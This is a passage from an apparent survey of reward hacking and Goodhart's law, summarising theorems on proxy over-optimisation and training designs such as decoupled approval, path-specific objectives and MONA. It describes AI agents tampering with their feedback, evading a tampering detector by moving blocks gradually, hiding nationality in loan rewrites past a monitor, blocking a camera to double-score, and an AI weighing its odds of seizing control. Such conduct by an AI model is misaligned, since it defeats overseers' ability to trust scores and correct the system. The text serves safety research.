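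The result depends on several assumptions. Total effort is fixed, so anything the system adds to one quality is taken from another, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder. Each quality is also assumed to depend only on the effort devoted to it. But if careful reasoning makes code both correct and readable, rewarding correctness improves readability too. Wang and Huang accept that this weakens the distortion, though they argue that some will remain unless improving the qualities the measure covers also improves all the others.

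The proof also assumes that the evaluation leaves some qualities out completely, but the stated axiom requires only that the evaluation produce fewer numbers than there are qualities. A single overall score would satisfy that axiom, and if it weighted every quality as the designer does, the system would divide its effort correctly. Baker's formula gives the same result, since a single measure with the target's weights achieves the full value.

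Wang and Huang anticipate this objection and reply that a single score controls only one direction of improvement and loses most of the information about the output. But one direction is enough if it is the one the designer wants. Such a score is hard to build in practice, and wide experience with imperfect reward models suggests that developers rarely manage it. This is a good reason to expect some distortion, but it is based on experience, not on the proof.

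A proposed "distortion index" is meant to predict where a system will go wrong. For each quality, the index is the weight the system acts on divided by the designer's weight. For example, if people who rate answers tend to prefer pleasing ones, the reward model gives pleasing the user too much weight, and the index predicts flattery. Developers can often calculate a reward model's weights directly, whereas an employer can rarely do the same for a human worker. Developers would still have to estimate their own weights and λ.

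The index is useful for comparing qualities but unreliable as an absolute measure. Wang and Huang state that a covered quality gets too little effort if its index is below 1. But in the coding example with λ = 0.5, lowering the tests' weight on correctness to 0.8 gives correctness an index of 0.9, and it still gets 76% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. This happens because maintenance has an index of only 0.5 and the two share a budget.

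Their second theorem concerns AI agents that use tools such as a browser or a database. Each tool adds a quality to evaluate, and so do many pairs of tools, because one tool's output may be the wrong input for another. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 10 tools produce 10 + 9 = 19 qualities, and 100 tools produce 100 + 990 = 1,090. A developer who adds one check per tool covers 53% of the qualities with 10 tools and 9% with 100. As the number of tools grows, the share covered falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows roughly with the square of that number.

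Falling coverage alone does not support Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit. The damage depends on how much reward the developer concentrates on the few qualities it can check. Suppose an output has 100 equally important qualities, the evaluation covers one of them with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The loss is then about 0.5%, less than the 5% in the example with two qualities, because the system still divides most of its effort evenly. If the evaluation instead puts a weight of 100 on that one quality, the loss is about 80%.

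Wang and Huang also conjecture that a capable enough system would start to make its outputs harder to evaluate, and that beyond this point greater capability could leave the designer worse off. They give a partial argument for this.

Wang and Huang report no experiments. In one example, a language model wrote more detailed biographies as its claims became less accurate. This fits the theory, but one example does not test the theorem about tools. They suggest a suitable test, which is to give the same model different numbers of tools and measure the qualities that its evaluation ignores. To isolate the effect of training, a developer would also need a version of each model with the same tools but no reward from the evaluation.

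## When further optimisation of a proxy stops helping

An incomplete proxy can still be useful for a while. A school that starts to reward test scores may get better teaching until teachers run out of ways to raise scores by teaching well. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the target falls while the proxy is still rising. Several mathematical results describe when this happens, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold in a given case.

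### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the target. They trained other reward models on its scores, optimised a language model against one of these proxies, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose and then fell.

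They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. If the new policy gives an output probability *P* and the old one gave it *Q*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(*P*/*Q*) over the new policy's outputs. It is zero if the two policies are the same. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold score with

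*d*(α − β*d*)

when the model wrote many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, and with

*d*(α − β log *d*)

for reinforcement learning. Here α describes how fast the target improves at first, and β how soon the proxy's errors take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the first formula peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10. The decline was less steep for larger reward models and for those with more training data, according to the summary by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

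The fitted numbers come from 2022 models, but similar curves have appeared since, for instance in one of the experiments with process reward models.

To find out how common the curve is outside language models, Karwowski and colleagues generated thousands of small environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. For each one, they generated a target reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. The target reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for commercial AI training.

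### Proxies that no policy can exploit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues studied whether a proxy can be safe however hard an agent optimises it. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected target. They proved that if the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning any set of probabilities over its actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same reward or rank all policies in the same order as the target.

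Suppose a coding model can return nothing, a plain program or a polished one, with target values of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3 respectively. The proxy ranks the three correctly, so if the model must always return the same kind of answer, switching to another kind can't raise the proxy and lower the target. But the model could also mix its answers. If it switches from always returning the plain program, which scores 1 on both measures, to returning a polished program 40% of the time and nothing 60% of the time, its average proxy score rises to 1.2 while its average target value falls to 0.8.

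The general reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two rewards weight these frequencies in truly different ways, some small adjustment to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change, but one limited to a short list of policies may not be able to. Restricted sets of policies can therefore have unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

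A hackable proxy can still lead to a good result. In the example, always returning a polished program earns the most proxy reward and is also best for the target. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every pair of policies, but a designer only needs the policies that training reaches to be good. Potential-based bonuses do not contradict the theorem, because adding one leaves a reward equivalent to the original.

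### Features that the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a more specific reason for proxies to fail. Its model, which the philosopher Sven Neth restates and criticises in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. The target depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature always uses more of them.

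If optimisation settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it without changing the score, then use the freed resources to increase a measured feature and get a higher score.

In Neth's example, the target is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x* alone. Neither *x* nor *y* can fall below zero, and resources allow only states where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The table shows an agent that starts at (3, 3), with some resources unused, and raises *x* using as few resources as it can.

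| *x* (the proxy) | *y* (omitted) | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The target rises while the agent uses up spare resources. After that, each gain in *x* reduces *y*, and the last gains reduce it the most. An agent that starts at (2, 2) reaches the same end point, but its target rises from 4 to 4.25. This is well below the best possible value of about 6.64, but better than doing nothing.

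Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition, compactness, and argued that optimisation eventually does harm when it holds. Neth objects that their theorem guarantees a fall only if the omitted features can go low enough, as the start at (2, 2) illustrates. Compactness also excludes every target with a worst possible value, even though a proxy for such a target can fail.

Neth suggests two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", the best states for the target all have some omitted feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today, so maximising the proxy makes the world worse. The start at (3, 3) meets both conditions, and the start at (2, 2) meets only the first.

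All these results depend on the features competing for resources. If they don't, as may be true of correctness and readability in code, the proof fails at its first step. The theorem also covers only the end of optimisation, so it gives no estimate of how soon the damage begins.

### The turning point and early stopping

Karwowski and colleagues explain the curve geometrically. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat sides. Each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's measures how much the two reward functions differ.

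Training that starts inside the solid first moves in the proxy's direction. The target rises too, as long as the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's is below 90 degrees. When training reaches a side, it turns and follows that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the target. Each further turn brings another chance of this, so the target is more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

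In a simplified example, two coordinates, *a* and *b*, start at zero, cannot be negative and can add up to at most 12. The proxy is 2*a* + *b* and the target is *a* + 2*b*, so the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Training first moves two steps in *a* for every step in *b*, until it reaches the limit at (8, 4), where the proxy is 20 and the target is 16. After that, the proxy can rise only if *a* increases and *b* decreases. Training ends at (12, 0), where the proxy is 24 and the target has fallen to 12.

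The first stretch raises the proxy by 2.24 for each unit of distance, and the second by only 0.71. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop. The designer assumes that the angle between proxy and target is at most θ, and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × the length of the proxy's direction vector.

In the example, that length is 2.24. With θ at 37 degrees, the threshold is 1.34, so training stops at (8, 4), before the target falls. If the designer knew the angle was below 18 degrees, the threshold would be below 0.71 and training would rightly continue, because a target so close to the proxy would still be rising.

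The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it can stop optimisation earlier than necessary. If the designer allows for 37 degrees and the proxy turns out to be exactly right, stopping at (8, 4) gives up 4 of the 24 points available. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Calculating the frequencies also takes a lot of computation in large environments, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ.

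Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. The stopping rule works without the exact point because it stops before any target within the assumed angle θ could start to fall, but it needs a trustworthy value of θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expensive evaluations of the target, such as expert judgments. That is plausible for a narrow task, but much harder for an assistant whose target includes everything its users care about.

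### Errors with heavy tails

Selecting for high proxy scores can also stop improving the target when there is no competition for resources. Suppose the proxy score is the target plus an error. An output can then score very high because it is very good or because its error is very large. Which reason is more common depends on whether the target or the error is more likely to take extreme values. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution, the bell curve, is light-tailed.

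In an invented example, outputs have target values of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each value is ten times rarer than the one before. The error is also a whole number and is independent of the target value. The table gives the average target value of outputs with a given score, for three kinds of error. In the last column, the probability of an error of *x* points is proportional to 1/(*x* + 1)³, which makes the error heavy-tailed.

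| Proxy score | Each extra point of error is 100 times rarer | Each extra point of error is 10 times rarer | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 3.89 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.89 | 50 | 0.11 |

When target and error have the same tail, all the ways of reaching a score of 4, from 4 + 0 to 0 + 4, are equally likely, so the average target is 2. With the heavy-tailed error, an error of 9 is only 1,000 times rarer than no error, while a target of 9 is a billion times rarer than a target of 0. Nearly every high score therefore comes mainly from error. As scores rise, the average target peaks at 0.55 and then falls back to 0.11, the average for all outputs, so a designer who accepts only the highest scores does no better than one who picks at random.

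Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both outcomes, assuming the error is independent of the target. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, stricter selection brings the expected target back to its ordinary average. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the expected target grows without limit as selection gets stricter. They call the first outcome catastrophic, but it means performance no better than the starting model's, which is not necessarily a disaster.

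Developers who train language models on human feedback usually keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the two models. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model has a one in a trillion chance of producing an output whose score is a million or more. Training could raise that chance to one in 10,000. The average reward would rise by at least 100, but the KL divergence would be below 0.002 because 99.99% of the outputs would be the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them.

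They then examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal. One reward model's scores for random text did too, but the other's were ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while moving the policy far from its start. These tests suggest that the two models' rewards have light tails, but the tests covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

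Gao, Schulman and Hilton found over-optimisation despite the light tails. According to Kwa and colleagues, this is probably because errors depend on the target. In a variant of their example, the target follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals the target except when the target is between −1 and 1, where it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. About one output in 200 is then a middling one that scores above 5, while only about one in 3.5 million has a target value that high. However strictly outputs are selected by score, their expected target value stays at about 1 or below, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

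*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the proxy does not help the target, from a strong form, in which it harms the target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and adds a benign form, in which the proxy becomes less informative but the target keeps rising.

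The benign form appears when target and error are both normal and the target varies more. If their variances are *a* and *b* and their covariance is *c*, the expected target among outputs that score above a high threshold *m* is roughly

*m*(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, outputs that score above 20 on the proxy have an expected target of about 16, so selecting on the proxy still helps a great deal. But the correlation between proxy and target among those outputs is only about 0.2, so a designer who looked only at them might conclude that the proxy had stopped working.

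The same formula gives a bad result if the error varies more than the target and tends to be high when the target is low. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the expected target is −*m*/4, so stricter selection makes the target worse even though the tails are light. This could happen if the answers that please users most are often the least accurate.

How heavy the tail of the error is does not fully predict the damage either. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the target averages 1 and large errors occur mainly where the target is small. The expected target among outputs scoring above 100 is about 0.0001 if the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*², but only about 0.000001 if it falls faster, as 1/*x*³. The lighter tail does more damage here because an error of a given size then requires an even smaller target.

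### Correlation under a reference policy

Designers often justify a proxy by showing that it correlates with the target in existing data. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan base their definition of reward hacking on this practice. They require the proxy to correlate with the target under a reference policy, such as the model before training, and say that reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the target than the reference policy.

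Suppose half of a model's outputs are poor and half are good, and both the proxy and the target give poor outputs 0 and good outputs 1. The exception is one output in 10,000, which is an exploit with a proxy score of 5 and a target value of −5. The correlation between proxy and target is about 0.98 because the exploit is rare, but a policy that maximises the proxy produces only exploits.

A short calculation shows how far a policy can safely move. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let *r* be their correlation. The proxy then equals *r* times the target plus √(1 − *r*²) times a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the target. When the policy changes, the average of the leftover part can rise by at most √χ². The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, under the reference policy, of (*P*/*Q* − 1)², where *P* and *Q* are the new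 and old probabilities. The gain in the target is therefore at least

(proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*.

A policy that always gives good answers doubles their frequency, so χ² is about 1. Its proxy gain is 1 standard deviation, and the formula guarantees a target gain of about 0.8. A policy that produces only exploits has a proxy gain of 9, but its χ² is about 10,000. The formula then subtracts about 20, so it no longer guarantees any target gain. The KL divergence for this policy is only about 9, so χ² penalises making a rare output common much more heavily than KL divergence does.

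The choice of what the divergence compares also matters. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in individual actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalising changes in the situations the agent reaches instead. A robot that becomes 1% more likely to leave its usual route at each step has hardly changed its actions, but over 200 steps it has an 87% chance of ending up somewhere new.

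### Very capable agents

Failures of this kind are often mild, as when the boat circles a lagoon. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when such failures become catastrophic. In the paper's model, the agent knows its environment, the proxy rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them, and nobody revises the proxy later.

They describe a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and pass the tests by changing the simulator. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would probably never get a change accepted.

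Their theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must carry about the target if maximising it is to be safe. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*. The other quantities are *p*, the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome it aims for (taking the easiest one), and *v*, which is close to the performance of an agent that maximises an arbitrary reward unrelated to the target. The number of bits must be at least

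(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*v*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *v*))].

The part in brackets grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome. Dividing by *p* raises the total to account for the alternatives the proxy must also identify, since many safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable.

If *V* is 0.5, *v* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two outputs gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices, which is a lot of work but possible. If safe outcomes are so rare that *v* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the minimum rises to about 500 million bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for real tasks, with terabytes to describe one outcome and millions or billions of alternatives. The conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical depends on those figures, which are illustrations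 rather than measurements.

The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so the designer can't learn about one outcome from another. This is unrealistic because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. A second version lets outcomes within a group share the same value, but still assumes that the groups are independent. People's preferences probably have more structure than this, which would lower the amount of information required.

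Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent can be better than either full optimisation or none. However little information is available, some combination of a proxy and a limit on optimisation beats the best policy chosen without any information, as long as several policies tie for best without information and some of them turn out better than others. The proof does not show how to find the proxy or the limit.

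### Objections and replies

Many of these results show what can happen, not what usually happens. The hackability theorem requires only one bad change of policy, and the result on KL penalties requires only one bad policy. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward did not rise and then fall in about four in five cases. A designer may reasonably give little weight to a possible failure that training never reaches.

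But training searches for policies with high proxy reward, so it is more likely to find an exploit than random selection would be. The large differences between models in the Countdown-Code experiments suggest that how much more likely depends on the agent and the task. Experiments like these are needed to estimate how often training produces the failures that the theorems show are possible.

Maier and colleagues, by contrast, consider it plausible that strong optimisation does harm by default, because the gap between a proxy and its target is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. The theorems do not establish this. Normally distributed errors can be benign even when they depend on the target, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. But those tests did not measure how errors depend on the target, which may matter more than the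 tails.

The claim that limited optimisation can be safe is less controversial. The early-stopping rule, the χ² bound and the result on limited agents all support it. Choosing the limit is difficult because a tight one gives up much of the benefit, as the losses of 10% to 44% show, and a looser one requires knowledge of the target that the designer may not have.

Another objection is that proxies themselves may not be at fault. Neth accepts that they can help people make decisions when the target is too complicated to measure, and can improve outcomes in the short run. The harm in the model comes from maximising a fixed proxy indefinitely. In the example that starts at (3, 3), maximising *x* loses 1.75 compared with doing nothing and about 2.4 compared with maximising the target. If measuring the target uses resources worth 3, the designer would do better to leave things as they are. From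 (2, 2), maximising the proxy gains 0.25, so it is worthwhile if nothing better is available.

Neth still calls the problem of proxy failure "quite robust", and does not offer this as a defence of proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds, so that it always includes the features that currently matter most and least. But to choose those features, a designer would have to measure every feature and its importance, and would then have little need for a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps only with features that at least one of them measures.

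A less demanding approach is to stop whenever the target starts to fall, look for a better proxy and begin again. The designer then needs to know only whether the target is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, because damage may appear late or have a cause other than the proxy. A government that rewards farmers for one habitat measure might wrongly blame the measure when a drought reduces bird numbers, or miss a real decline until years after the payments began. Marklund and colleagues also favour updating the proxy during use, for instance by having the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

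The table lists the conditions and ways to check them. Most of the checks require measuring the target directly, at least on a small sample.

| Condition | Prediction | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can adjust its policy freely, and the proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the target (Skalse and colleagues) | Some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the target, though training may never make it | Save policies during training and compare how proxy and target rank them |
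| Omitted features compete with measured ones for resources (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell; Neth) | Maximising the proxy drives the omitted features to their minimum | Measure an omitted feature at several stages of optimisation |
| The angle between proxy and target is large, and training has reached the limits of what is possible (Karwowski and colleagues) | The target may rise and then fall | Estimate the angle from outcomes scored on both, and watch for a slowdown in the proxy's gains |
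| The error is independent of the target and has a much heavier tail (Kwa and colleagues) | The highest scores bring only an average target | Have people examine the highest-scoring outputs |
| The error depends on the target (Majka and El-Mhamdi) | The target may fall even with light tails | Measure the error separately for good, middling and poor outputs |
| The correlation holds only under the reference policy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | The proxy is reliable for small changes and may fail after large ones | Measure the correlation again on the new policy's outputs |
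| A very capable agent maximises a fixed proxy that carries little information (Marklund and colleagues) | The outcome is catastrophic | In a simulation, vary the agent's capability and the amount of feedback behind the proxy |

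## Removing the incentive instead of paying against it

Checks, penalties and better measures are meant to outweigh what the agent gains from the unwanted act, but they leave that gain in place. A designer can sometimes remove the gain instead, either by preventing the act from changing the payment or by making the act worthless to the agent.

In the fertiliser example, basing the future limit on a past year would remove the €20 a farmer gained by using more this year, but the extra fertiliser would still earn the farmer €60 from the crops. Fixed base acres and fixed classification dates for grassland remove an incentive in the same way, as long as farmers believe the government won't change the acres or dates.

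An AI system in training may gain nothing from an unwanted act except reward. If a higher score is all a model gains by tampering with a test, then ensuring that tampering doesn't raise the score removes the whole incentive.

### Buying the right to convert land

With a permanent easement, a government or conservation trust buys a landowner's right to do certain things with the land, such as plough it or build on it. The owner can still graze or sell the land, but the restriction binds every later owner.

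The price of an easement is normally the difference between the land's market value with and without the right the owner gives up. Suppose an acre of pasture is worth $4,000 if the owner may plough it and $2,800 if not. The easement costs $1,200, the same as paying $60 a year forever at 5% interest. A farmer on a yearly contract, though, can reconsider whenever it ends. If crop prices rise and ploughing would earn an extra $100 a year, the farmer will leave the scheme unless the government pays more. English farmers had this choice when their conservation agreements ended, and an easement would have taken it away.

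Easements cost much more upfront. At these prices, $1.2 million buys permanent protection for 1,000 acres or one year's protection for 20,000. The buyer also has to pay for valuations and legal work, and cannot easily move the protection if other land later turns out to matter more.

An easement takes away the legal right to plough, but ploughing would still earn the owner $100 an acre. Someone therefore has to check the land for as long as the easement lasts, though ploughing is easy to see from a satellite. The buyer has already paid, so it has no yearly subsidy to withhold and may have to ask a court to order the owner to restore the grass. Such an order can be a stronger threat than a subsidy cut, because restoring a field may cost more than any yearly payment.

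If the buyer pays more for land that seems likely to be built on, the owner has an incentive to apply for permission to build. A flat price per acre removes that incentive, but it appeals most to owners who never meant to plough or build. As with other land retirement, the owner may also use the money to plough a field that the easement doesn't cover.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

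An AI agent may be able to alter the feedback it learns from. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to train such an agent without rewarding it for tampering with that feedback.

At each step, the agent's policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out the first and asks its supervisor about the second. The supervisor rates the second action by its likely long-term consequences, and the training algorithm makes that action more or less probable according to the rating. If the first action tampers with the ratings, the false rating goes to whatever action the agent happened to ask about.

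Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The correct rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the rating recorded at that step.

| Feedback rule | Average rating for working | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the action taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Rate a separately drawn action | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Rate a separately drawn action, but tampering raises only the ratings of tampering | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

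In the second row, tampering raises both averages by 5, so working keeps its true advantage of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general if tampering adds the same amount to every rating. They consider that assumption too strong for many real settings, and the last row shows what can happen without it. Even in that row, working would earn the higher average if the agent tampered less than 10% of the time. They suspect that decoupling may often work in such cases, provided the agent seldom takes actions that raise their own ratings.

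In the main experiment, an agent collected apples in a simulated three-dimensional world. The program stored each reward or rating as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could push or throw these blocks. The table gives the results for ordinary reinforcement learning and for one family of approval methods.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
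| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval earned about 7% less than training with secure feedback. A second version, which estimates the value of each action, tampered in 12% of episodes and earned 11.9, or about 20% less. The 6% in the last row was probably accidental, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks.

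Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval. An agent that learns only from the rating of its next action has no reason to look for the blocks, and this one tampered only when it came across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

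The comparison favours the approval methods in one respect, because their ratings came from a network already trained on the game with secure rewards. A human supervisor would know less and would have to judge actions whose results nobody sees.

### Ignoring reward gained through a forbidden route

A recommendation system can earn more clicks by finding articles its users like, or by changing their preferences so that they like whatever is easiest to predict. A reward for the right kind of preferences is hard to write. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest removing any reason for the agent to influence preferences.

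The designer first marks part of the environment, such as the users' preferences, as "delicate", then chooses a default for how that part would develop without the agent's influence, for instance that it stays as it is. A simulation calculates what each action would earn if the delicate part followed the default. The agent learns from that figure instead of the reward it would actually collect, so any reward gained by changing the delicate part is left out.

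In a small example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets 10. Under the path-specific objective, the simulation keeps the person on the short path whatever the agent does. Pushing doesn't clear the way, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1.

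A side-effect penalty could also prevent the push, but it might give the agent a reason to keep the person where they are. The path-specific agent has no such reason. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because the simulation now starts with the path clear.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained recommendation systems on simulated users who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change something doesn't protect it from unintended changes, so the method is safe only if the delicate part can withstand ordinary use.

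The loss in performance depends on how much reward comes through the forbidden route. The loss was nine points out of ten in the ice-cream example and almost nothing in the recommendation experiment. The method also needs a causal model good enough to simulate events that never happened, because experiments alone generally cannot identify these effects over several steps. And someone has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is partly a moral question.

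### Rewarding steps by their foreseen merit

Some reward hacks take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. An agent might first make its own test easier and then pass it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the first step because it leads to a higher reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stops later rewards from counting towards earlier steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

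After each step, an overseer estimates how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing the outcome. The agent learns from this estimate and any immediate reward for the step, but not from later rewards. It can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step is worthwhile.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Suppose simple and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the code then scores 1.0 on the simple tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. With ordinary training, simple tests earn a total of 1.9 and thorough ones 1.5, so the model learns to write simple tests. With MONA, the code's score doesn't count toward the reward for writing the tests, so both kinds earn 0.9. The model then has no reason to prefer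 simple tests, and thorough ones would earn more if an overseer scored them even at 0.95.

The results matched this reasoning. The ordinarily trained model earned more measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA model did better on those tests, even though both methods used the same scores for each step.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality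 did not detect this. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

A third task was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the experiment's recorded results. The ordinarily trained agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

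Perfect approval is rarely available, so Heath also tried approval from a learned model. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

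The MONA paper reports that hacking returned when approval depended on results. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and its score served as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, this time to the frozen copy. Approval based on results brings back the incentive MONA had removed, because the reward for a summary again depends on the hidden hint.

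An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that are good for reasons the overseer cannot foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. That move would have been hard to teach with MONA. Its designers therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and saw it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer check. Letting the agent learn from a few later steps would recover some of the lost performance, but in the grid experiment longer horizons also led to more hacking.

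The method does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that stores the expected answers. The agent can still gain by making a poor step look good to the overseer.

### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

These training designs try to avoid rewarding an unwanted act. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead accepts that an AI may already have picked up an unwanted aim, and proposes satisfying that aim so that the AI has little left to gain. It compares such aims to hunger, which is harmless in people who have enough to eat but can lead them to steal if they don't.

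The main example is an AI that wants high scores. Developers could give it a high score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and might add a small bonus for doing the task well. Giving the high score would take very few resources. For example, developers could calculate a training update from it and never apply that update to the model in use.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and adjust the payment until the AI had no preference. An AI that trusts the developers then gains from trying to seize control only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99%. If it thinks there is only a 60% chance that the developers will keep paying, the threshold falls to about 59%.

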